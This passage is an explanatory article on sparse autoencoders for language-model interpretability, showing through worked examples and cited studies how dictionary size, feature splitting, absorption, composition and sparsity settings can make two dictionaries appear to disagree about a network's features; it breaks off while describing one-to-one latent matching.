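# Feature splitting and dictionary size as a confound in claims that neural networks learn the same features

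## What does it mean for features to converge?

Features converge when separately trained neural networks, or separate analyses of one network, arrive at the same internal concepts. Researchers often test for convergence with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that break a larger network's internal activity into a long list of simpler parts, called a dictionary. They build two dictionaries and measure agreement by the share of entries that appear in both. But a longer dictionary tends to divide a concept more finely, which researchers call feature splitting, and two dictionaries of equal length can divide it differently by chance. A low share of matching entries may therefore reflect how the dictionaries divided the concepts rather than what the networks learned.

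### From neurons to directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its activations. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer. The layer has 512 neurons, so each token's activations are a point in a 512-dimensional space.

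Reading such a vector one neuron at a time often fails. A single neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called "polysemantic", and they can arise in at least two ways. The first is only a matter of coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two properties stored along the two axes of a plane. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties, but the two directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

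The other is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Overlap is tolerable when few properties are present at once. For example, a network can represent three properties as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is active, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers its strength exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

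In both cases, researchers look for a direction in the space, which need not line up with any neuron. They work from the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that an activation vector is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly the property it represents is present.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to find those directions from the activations alone. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, its encoder produces $m$ new numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

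$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each of the $m$ units is a latent, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation on this input. When a latent is active, it adds its decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction, scaled by $f_i(x)$. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from going negative and sets most of them to zero. The experimenter chooses $m$, which is called the dictionary size or width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons.

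Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The usual report of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and L0 stayed between about 35 and 44 throughout. A dictionary more than a hundred times as large was still describing each token with roughly the same number of entries.

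Four variants recur in the literature, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes negative values and penalises the sum of the activations, which also shrinks the activations that remain.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, with no need for a penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest $b \times k$ activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so one input can use more latents than another.
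- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents.

These losses reward accurate reconstruction from few active latents and have no term for meaning. If two quite different dictionaries do this equally well, the objective does not distinguish between them.

### Latents and features

A latent is an entry in the dictionary that an SAE learns. A feature is a property of the input that the studied network represents, such as "this token is a comma". Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) formalized this distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assumed that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown network features, and aimed for a dictionary with a learned direction close to every network feature.

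The network's features are never available during training, so researchers have to infer whether a latent has captured one from indirect evidence, such as the text on which the latent fires. The aim also requires only that each feature have a good match among the latents, so a dictionary could achieve it and still contain thousands of latents that correspond to no single feature.

Shi and colleagues also distinguish recovering a feature's value from identifying its direction. We may be able to tell from the activations that a comma is present without having found the direction along which the network stores that fact. Two SAEs can therefore both reconstruct a layer well but learn different directions for its features.

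Much of the literature uses "feature" for both a network's features and an SAE's latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on the same network, so the network's features were the same in both runs, but the latents differed. Each SAE could have captured a different subset of the network's features, or the two could have represented the same features in different ways. The word "features" in the title is compatible with either explanation.

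### Three kinds of comparison

The narrowest test is to train two SAEs of the same size on one network, changing only the seed, the number that fixes an SAE's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose did this, giving both SAEs the same data in the same order. Because latents come in no particular order, they matched latents across the two SAEs by the similarity of their directions, and many had no close counterpart. This result bears on a belief that Paulo and Belrose find behind many of the hopes for SAEs, that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that an SAE can uncover it. It cannot show that networks diverge, because both SAEs were trained on the same network. It does provide a baseline, since SAEs trained on two different networks should not be expected to agree more closely than two trained on the same network.

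Other studies keep the network and change the dictionary size. Leask and colleagues trained all their GPT-2 SAEs on the same layer, so the decoder directions lie in one space, and a researcher can compare them directly or even move a latent from one SAE into another. If a larger dictionary kept every entry of a smaller one and added new entries, that would suggest that bigger SAEs are filling in a fixed list. If the larger dictionary instead divides the old content differently, the list depends on the chosen dictionary size. Leask and colleagues call a fixed list "canonical" if it is unique, complete, and made of units that do not break down further.

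Only comparisons between SAEs trained on different networks can give direct evidence about whether networks converge, and these are the hardest comparisons to make. The two activation spaces may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the first coordinate of one network need not correspond to the first coordinate of the other. One way around this is to compare behaviour, for example whether two latents fire on the same text. Bricken and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on different transformers produced mostly similar features, which resembled each other more than they resembled their own model's neurons. They took this as a sign that features have "some existence beyond individual models".

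A disagreement between networks is harder to interpret than an agreement. The two networks may represent different things, or the disagreement may come from the SAEs, which started from different random weights and perhaps had different sizes or levels of sparsity. Each of these differences can produce unmatched latents even when the networks represent the same things. Unless a study measures how much SAEs trained on the same network disagree, it cannot determine how much of the disagreement between two networks comes from the networks themselves.

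### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Convergence matters beyond interpretability because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It starts from the observation that a summary much smaller than a system can usually hold all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it. For example, one can predict how a gas will affect its surroundings from its temperature, pressure and volume, without tracking the individual molecules. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth also claims that most human concepts are summaries of this sort, and that "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts". If he is right, an AI system would already have concepts close to the ones people use to say what they want, which would make alignment much easier.

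The natural abstraction hypothesis is about a system's internal structure. In the discussion of his post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth rejected a proposal to test it by checking whether different systems make the same predictions, because they could do so with very different internal structures. SAEs are attractive as evidence because they describe internal structure, and for the same reason, disagreement between runs can also count against the hypothesis. If a network contains the natural concepts, and if an SAE lists the concepts a network contains, then two SAEs trained on the same network should return the same list, but they don't.

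The argument is valid, but it has two premises, and the failure could lie with the SAE rather than the network. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a universal list of features. That leaves open whether the network itself has such a list.

The hypothesis also permits more variation than a simple count of matches does. Wentworth accepted, in the same discussion, that people may use finer or coarser abstractions, such as seventeen notions of snow instead of one. He ruled out two notions of snow that are arbitrarily close and yet different. He illustrated this with points scattered in six clumps. One clustering algorithm may find all six and another may merge them into two or three, but he did not expect a continuum of groupings in between. On this account, a dictionary with one entry for snow is consistent with a dictionary that has seventeen,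 so a test that scores them as disagreeing does not test the hypothesis.

### When a latent has no match

Suppose that run A has a latent that fires on punctuation, while run B instead has separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. This example adapts one from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which points out that "comma" implies "punctuation mark", so each specific direction implicitly contains the general one. A rule that allows each latent one partner can match at most one of B's three latents to A's. At least two are therefore orphans, latents without a close counterpart in the other dictionary, and all three are if B's directions are specific enough. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the runs had learned different things about punctuation.

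The difference here is one of granularity, meaning how coarsely or finely each dictionary divides a concept. When B's comma latent fires, A's punctuation latent should fire too. More generally, A's latent should be active roughly where any of B's three latents is active, and comparing groups of latents should reveal agreement that comparing single latents misses. The match may be imperfect, because a general latent sometimes stops firing on cases that a specific latent has taken over, a failure called absorption.

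Regrouping does not always help. Some content occupies a plane or a larger subspace of the activation space, with no preferred set of axes. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents traced a closed loop for the names of the weekdays. The loop needs at least two dimensions, and if the days sit evenly around a circle, one pair of axes may serve about as well as another. Two runs could therefore produce axes at different angles that describe the same circle. In larger subspaces, no axis in one set may closely match any axis in the other. In four dimensions, for example, two sets of perpendicular axes can span the same space even though every axis of one set is at least 60 degrees from every axis of the other. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ask whether, when a latent fails to reappear in a new run, its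 direction is absent from the new dictionary or the SAE uses a different basis for the same region. Answering this requires comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span, because pairing individual latents cannot distinguish the two cases.

The match may also have failed because the content really is different, and B has nothing that covers punctuation under any grouping or choice of axes. If so, B should reconstruct activations worse on exactly the inputs where A's latent fires. Leask and colleagues found such a case. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 latents on the same layer had nothing similar. On text where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by about twice as much as the larger one's.

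When one dictionary lacks a feature that another has, the implication depends on whether both were trained on the same network. Both of those SAEs were trained on GPT-2, so whatever "make sure" corresponds to was available to both, and the smaller dictionary left it out. If the dictionaries come from different networks, a missing feature could mean that one network never represented it, and only that would be divergence in the sense that matters for Wentworth's hypothesis. A single pair of dictionaries can contain failures of all these kinds, so the experiments need to measure what share of the unmatched latents each kind accounts for.

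## Why does dictionary size change how a concept is divided?

Changing the size of a dictionary changes which solutions have a low loss, even though the network and its activations stay the same. Researchers have described four ways this affects how latents cover a concept. Two of them, feature splitting and absorption, appeared in the punctuation example. The third is composition, in which one latent combines two independent features. The fourth is hedging, in which correlated features merge because the dictionary has fewer latents than the network has features.

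### The first reports of splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, in their SAEs for a one-layer transformer. One of their examples is base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and a dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

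Of the three latents, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. This latent fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Together, the three latents seemed to cover the tokens that the single latent had fired on.

The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model has to predict. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another in a base64 string. The latent for digits therefore gave much less support to predicting a digit next.

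The latents for technical writing generally became more specific as the dictionary grew, but some merged while others split from one size to the next, so they did not form a simple tree. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which favoured general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had one for "the" in machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup".

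Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network has many specific features, grouped in clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary would then have roughly one latent summarizing each cluster, while a larger one would have separate latents for the features within it.

### Why splitting lowers the loss

A small calculation shows why the broad latent disappears instead of remaining alongside the narrow ones. Suppose the activation vector on every base64 token is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and one of three equally common subtype vectors of length 0.5. All four vectors are perpendicular to each other.

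With a single latent, the best decoder direction is the average of the three sums, which leaves a squared error of about 0.17 on each token. With three latents, each pointing along one of the sums, the error is zero and still only one latent is active on each token. A dictionary could also keep a latent for the shared direction and add three for the subtypes. This also gives zero error, but two latents are active on each token, and their activations add up to 1.5 instead of about 1.12. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when the three subtype latents replace the general one than when they are added to it.

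A small dictionary may have too few latents to split base64 into several features, because each extra latent for base64 leaves one fewer for something else. Whether base64 splits at a given dictionary size depends on how common it is and how much error the split removes, compared with how much error the same latents could remove elsewhere.

In this example the subtypes exist in the activations, but splitting can lower the loss even when they don't. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and colleagues in which the data have only two features to find, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to predict which of two people is receiving something.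 A position attribute with only two values was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident meaning. The number of latents that cover a property is therefore poor evidence of how many finer features the network has.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asked whether splitting would stop if the dictionary kept growing. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing straight at that input's activation vector could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, just as a straight line is shorter than a route with a corner. With enough latents, one latent per data point is therefore an optimal solution. Points can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's bias, and points very close to the bias need no latent. Splitting therefore has a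 limit, but the limit depends on the geometry of the data and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and it need not equal the number of features in the network.

### Absorption, worked with numbers

Splitting removes the broad latent, whereas absorption leaves a broad latent that still appears to represent the whole concept but fails to activate on some instances of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the phenomenon and traced it to hierarchies, in which a child feature occurs only when its parent does. For example, "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S".

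Suppose the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. Let their directions be perpendicular unit vectors, $p$ and $c$. An SAE with one latent along each direction reconstructs every input exactly. So does an SAE whose child latent points along the normalised sum, $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, and whose parent latent is zero whenever the child is present.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents: parent, child | Absorbed: parent, child |
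|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| **Mean L1** | | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| **L0** | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The absorbed version is sparser by both measures and reconstructs the input equally well. Its parent latent has the correct decoder direction and fires only on inputs that contain the parent feature, but it misses a fifth of those inputs.

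Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on synthetic data containing four features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When they made one of the rarer features a child of the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs containing the child, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of both features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected. The SAE had as many latents as there were features in both runs, so the hierarchy alone was enough to cause absorption.

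Absorption can also be partial. In a variant where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. It appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has a fixed number of active latents, because covering two features with one latent frees another to reduce error elsewhere.

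### The proof and its limit

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption can lower the loss. They considered a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption to full absorption as a number $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1:

- The parent latent has encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and decoder direction $p$.
- The child latent has encoder direction $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta p$.

When only the parent is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $p$. When both are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

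$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every $\delta$. The mean L1, with the frequencies from the example above, is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

This mean L1 falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so training that moves along this family will move towards full absorption. It ends at 0.25 instead of 0.271 because the proof doesn't rescale decoder directions to length 1. With rescaling, the mean L1 still falls throughout, from 0.30 to 0.271. L0 stays at 0.30 for every $\delta$ below 1, because the parent latent is still weakly active, and drops to 0.25 only at $\delta = 1$.

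Shi and colleagues point out that the proof only compares solutions within one family, with perpendicular features of fixed strength and no biases. It doesn't show that the best solution overall absorbs, because some SAE outside the family might have a lower loss.

### When features stay separate

Dorrell approached the problem from the other side, by asking what must be true of any dictionary that is already optimal. The answer is a condition on how latents fire together. For a pair of latents $a$ and $b$, each of which is inactive on some inputs, it reduces to this:

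$$\min_{x:\,f_a(x)=0}\left(\frac{f_b(x)}{\bar f_b}-1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta_{ab} \;\le\; \max_{x:\,f_a(x)=0}\left(\frac{f_b(x)}{\bar f_b}-1\right)$$

Here $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, $\bar f_b$ is the mean activation of $b$, and the minimum and maximum run over inputs on which $a$ is inactive. Roughly, $b$ has to vary enough while $a$ is inactive, and the amount required depends on $\theta_{ab}$.

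If the parent and child occurred independently, the child would sometimes be present without the parent, and the middle term could lie anywhere between −1 and 19. A cosine is always between −1 and 1, so the condition would hold at any angle. But a true child never occurs without its parent, so both ends of the range are −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, meaning that the two directions are identical. A parent and child with perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, so they fail the condition.

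The reason is that activations can't be negative. The parent's latent is active wherever the child is present, so training can reduce the parent's activation there and tilt the child's decoder direction to compensate. In the proof, $\delta$ parameterizes this path. If the child sometimes occurred alone, an exact reconstruction along the path would require a negative activation from the parent's latent.

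The absorbed solution satisfies the condition because its two latents never fire together, and each one varies over its full range while the other is off. Splitting also satisfies it. If a dictionary replaces a "dog" latent with one for each breed, the new latents are mutually exclusive too. Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which the parent latent becomes a category for "none of the others".

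This fills part of the gap that Shi and colleagues identified, because it rules out an optimal dictionary with separate latents for a parent and its child, but it doesn't determine which alternative training will produce. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to an idealised form of dictionary learning that chooses the best activations for each input directly, without an encoder.

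Trained SAEs seem to respect it. Dorrell tested about 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 on web text like the SAE's training data and found no violations in about 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed code or French and German Wikipedia, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words, rarely active on English text, fired so widely on French that it became the parent of a grammatical latent. Whether two latents form a hierarchy therefore depends on the data, so SAEs trained on different text may divide the same network's features differently.

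### Measuring absorption with first letters

To detect absorption in a real model, researchers need to know when a general latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues used spelling because a word's first letter is unambiguous. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the model's activations on the new word. As a reference, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

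In one of these SAEs, a latent appeared to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

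They then tested whether the model relied on that contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while no other latent had much effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had an effect. So the "short" latent supplied the information that the word starts with S.

Their absorption rate counts such cases among words held out from the probe's training, in four steps:

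1. Find the main latents for a letter. There may be more than one, since some SAEs had separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are inactive but the probe gives the right letter.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction has at least a slight similarity to the probe's.
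4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The average absorption rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, reaching about 0.35 in the worst SAEs. Size plausibly matters because absorption needs a specific latent to take over from a general one, and a dictionary too small for a "short" latent has to represent the word with more general latents. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small language models, and no setting of size or sparsity in Gemma Scope eliminated it.

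These rates are rough, since they come from a single task and depend on thresholds set by hand. The measure misses cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent still fires weakly, so Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has estimated its false positive rate. It also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a different token. The direction of the trend is more informative than the exact rates, because it means two dictionaries of different sizes can share a "starts with S" latent whose exceptions differ between them.

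### Composition

Absorption needs a hierarchy, or something close to one, but composition can join features that are completely independent. Suppose every input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, and all nine combinations are equally common. The network has a direction of length 1 for each shape and each colour, with all six perpendicular to each other.

Six latents, one for each direction, reconstruct every input exactly. Two are active at a time, so L0 is 2 and the mean L1 is also 2. Nine latents, one for each combination, also reconstruct every input exactly, but only one is active at a time, with an activation of 1.41, so L0 is 1 and the mean L1 is 1.41. A sparsity penalty therefore favours combination latents such as "blue square" once the dictionary has room for all nine. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find True Features?* (Till, 2024) argues similarly that an SAE with enough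 latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

Dorrell derived a test for whether another latent could lower the loss, and it leads to the same result. An L1 penalty shrinks every active latent slightly, by $\lambda$ in Dorrell's version of the loss. More latents can't lower the loss if the reconstruction error on every input has a length of at most $\lambda$. With six latents, two are active and each falls short by $\lambda$ in perpendicular directions, so the error has length $1.41\lambda$ and more latents would help. With nine, the error has length exactly $\lambda$, so more latents would not help. The six separate latents are a good solution at their own size, because no colour depends on any shape, and they become inferior only when the dictionary can grow.

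As features are added, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds the size of any dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each has its own, or 100 if each colour-shape pair does. Adding ten textures raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. A large dictionary can therefore combine only some of its features, presumably those that occur together often enough to justify the extra latents.

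Composition is easy to mistake for the discovery of finer features. Between the two dictionaries, one "blue" latent would be replaced by "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", which looks just like the splitting of base64. Each new latent would also be easy to describe in words. The base64 latents may also be composites. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that "digits in base64" is a specific feature of the network, but it could instead be a combination of a feature for base64 and another for digits.

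If the decoder direction for each specific feature, such as "blue square", is only the sum of a color direction and a shape direction, then the difference between "blue square" and "blue circle" equals the difference between "red square" and "red circle", apart from scaling. A feature whose direction also had a component of its own would break that pattern. Leask and colleagues looked for components shared between features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first.

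### Too few latents

Small dictionaries also distort features, though in a different way, so they are no safer as a reference. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that if an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, it mixes components of correlated features into one latent. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold for SAEs trained on language models. The effect is stronger in narrower SAEs.

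To see why dictionary size matters, suppose the dictionary has only one latent for both the parent and the child from the absorption example. If the latent points exactly along the parent's direction, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child on 5% of inputs, for a mean squared error of 0.050. Tilting the latent to include about 0.24 units of the child for every unit of the parent adds a small error when the parent occurs alone, but removes a larger error when both are present. The mean squared error drops to 0.038, and the number of active latents doesn't change.

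The reconstruction term causes this effect, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Dorrell reached a compatible theoretical result, showing that if an optimal dictionary has a "dog" latent and no room for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

As the dictionary grows, the parent latent can change from one distorted form to another. In a small dictionary it fires on every case but its direction is slightly off, while in a larger one its direction is exact but it doesn't fire on the child's cases. *A is for Absorption* found that absorption increases with dictionary size, and *Feature Hedging* found that mixing increases as size falls, so there may be no size that avoids both.

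Whether the merged latent counts as an error depends on what the SAE is meant to recover. Shi and colleagues note that networks can also merge correlated features. If the network has only one direction for a pair of properties, a dictionary that uses one latent for the pair describes the network correctly, and a larger dictionary that separates them may not.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have the right number of latents and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this using synthetic data with a known L0, the average number of features present on an input. Their smallest experiment had five features, with an average of two present at once, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. But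 when they started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

The explanation is similar to that for hedging, except that the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few dictionary entries. If an input contains two features but the SAE can use only one latent, mixing a little of the missing feature into that latent reduces the error on average. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5, and its mean squared error was 2.73. An SAE they built with the true feature directions and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At that level of sparsity, the wrong dictionary therefore has a lower loss than the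 right one, which undermines the usual practice of judging SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0.

Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, although many of the others remained correct. With too low an L0, every latent was affected.

For real models, the right L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many levels of sparsity. They estimated how mixed the latents were by measuring how strongly the decoder directions overlapped with arbitrary inputs. The estimate rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers when L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

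That doesn't make an L0 of 200 correct in general. *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE.

Dictionary size and sparsity therefore can't be judged separately. Suppose a TopK SAE, which needs no sparsity penalty, is trained on the colours and shapes. If $k$, the number of active latents, is 1, exact reconstruction requires all nine combined latents, and a dictionary of six latents has to mix features or leave some out. If $k$ is 2, six separate latents are enough. A dictionary of nine could then learn either the six separate latents, with three left over, or the nine combined ones. Both give zero error, so the loss doesn't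 determine which a training run will produce.

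## How can a difference in granularity look like a difference in features?

When two dictionaries divide the same content differently, the agreement a researcher finds depends on the measure of similarity between latents and the rule for pairing them. Splitting and absorption lower some similarity measures and leave others unchanged. They also change the number of latents available for pairing, which can raise or lower the agreement score.

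### Comparing two latents

The usual measure is the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The decoder cosine applies this to the decoder directions of a latent $j$ in one SAE and a latent $k$ in another. With primes marking the other SAE, and all directions scaled to length 1, it is

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d'_k$$

Decoder cosines are only meaningful if both SAEs were trained on the same activation space. The activation cosine instead compares when two latents fire, and how strongly:

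$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f'_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k'^2]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Activations are never negative, so this cosine lies between 0 and 1. Some studies use the ordinary correlation coefficient, which subtracts each latent's mean activation first. For latents that rarely fire, the two measures are almost equal. Both can compare latents from separate networks, provided the networks process the same text.

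Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that the decoder cosine and activation cosine of two latents do not constrain each other, even if the SAEs reconstruct every input exactly. For example, if two latents share a direction but one fires only when a property is weak and the other only when it is strong, their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation cosine is 0. Conversely, if two properties always occur together at equal strength, the latents for them will have an activation cosine of 1 even if their directions are perpendicular.

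A third option is causal similarity, which compares how the network's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. Two latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects on the output if the output depends only on the small component in which their directions differ.

### What splitting and absorption do to each cosine

Suppose one latent in a small dictionary splits into $n$ latents in a larger one. Each new latent keeps the original decoder direction and fires at the original strength on a separate part of the original's inputs. The decoder cosine between each new latent and the original is then 1.

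The activation cosine is lower, because each part is silent on most of the inputs where the original fires. Let $m$ be the original's mean squared activation and $m_i$ that of part $i$. The two latents overlap only on part $i$'s inputs, where they are equal, so $\mathbb{E}[f f'_i] = m_i$ and

$$\rho = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If a latent splits into $n$ equal parts, the cosine between its activations and those of each part is $\sqrt{1/n}$, or 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. Studies often count two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. If that rule is applied to activations, a latent split in two matches each of its parts and a latent split in three matches none, although the content is the same in both cases. The same threshold can be stricter when applied to the correlation coefficient. If the original latent fires at a constant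 strength on a quarter of all inputs, its correlation with each half is 0.65.

Real splits usually change the directions too. In the earlier base64 example, the small dictionary's single latent has a decoder cosine of 0.93 with each of its three replacements, but its activation cosine with each is still 0.58.

Absorption has the opposite effect on a specific latent. The absorbed child latent in the earlier example points along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, so its decoder cosine with a latent for the child alone is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, just above the 0.7 threshold. Suvorikova and colleagues showed that if the parent feature is $r$ times as strong as the child, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A parent only 3% stronger than its child therefore brings the cosine below the threshold.

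Deeper hierarchies lower the decoder cosine further. The word "short" starts with "sh", and every word that starts with "sh" starts with S. If a latent for "short" absorbs both more general features, its direction is the normalised sum of three perpendicular vectors. Its cosine with the pure "short" direction is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so it would be classed as an orphan in a decoder comparison. It still fires on the same inputs as the pure latent, but more strongly by a constant factor, so the cosine between their activations is 1.

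The parent latent keeps its decoder direction. But if it stops firing on a fifth of its cases, as in the same example, the cosine similarity between its activations and those of an intact parent latent is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89.

| Latent, compared with its counterpart | Decoder cosine | Activation cosine |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal parts after a split | 1 | 0.71 |
| One of three equal parts after a split | 1 | 0.58 |
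| Parent that has lost a fifth of its cases | 1 | 0.89 |
| Child that has absorbed one general feature | 0.71 | 1 |
| Child that has absorbed two general features | 0.58 | 1 |

Requiring a latent to pass several tests makes this worse. Some studies also compare encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires. In the family of SAEs that Chanin and colleagues used for their proof, the fully absorbed parent latent has the encoder direction $p - c$, whose cosine with $p$ is also 0.71. A rule that requires both encoder and decoder cosines to reach 0.7 therefore leaves both the parent and the child close to the threshold.

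### Giving each latent one partner

After computing the similarity of every pair of latents, the researcher has to decide which pairs count as matches. One-to-one matching gives each latent at most one partner and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find these pairs.

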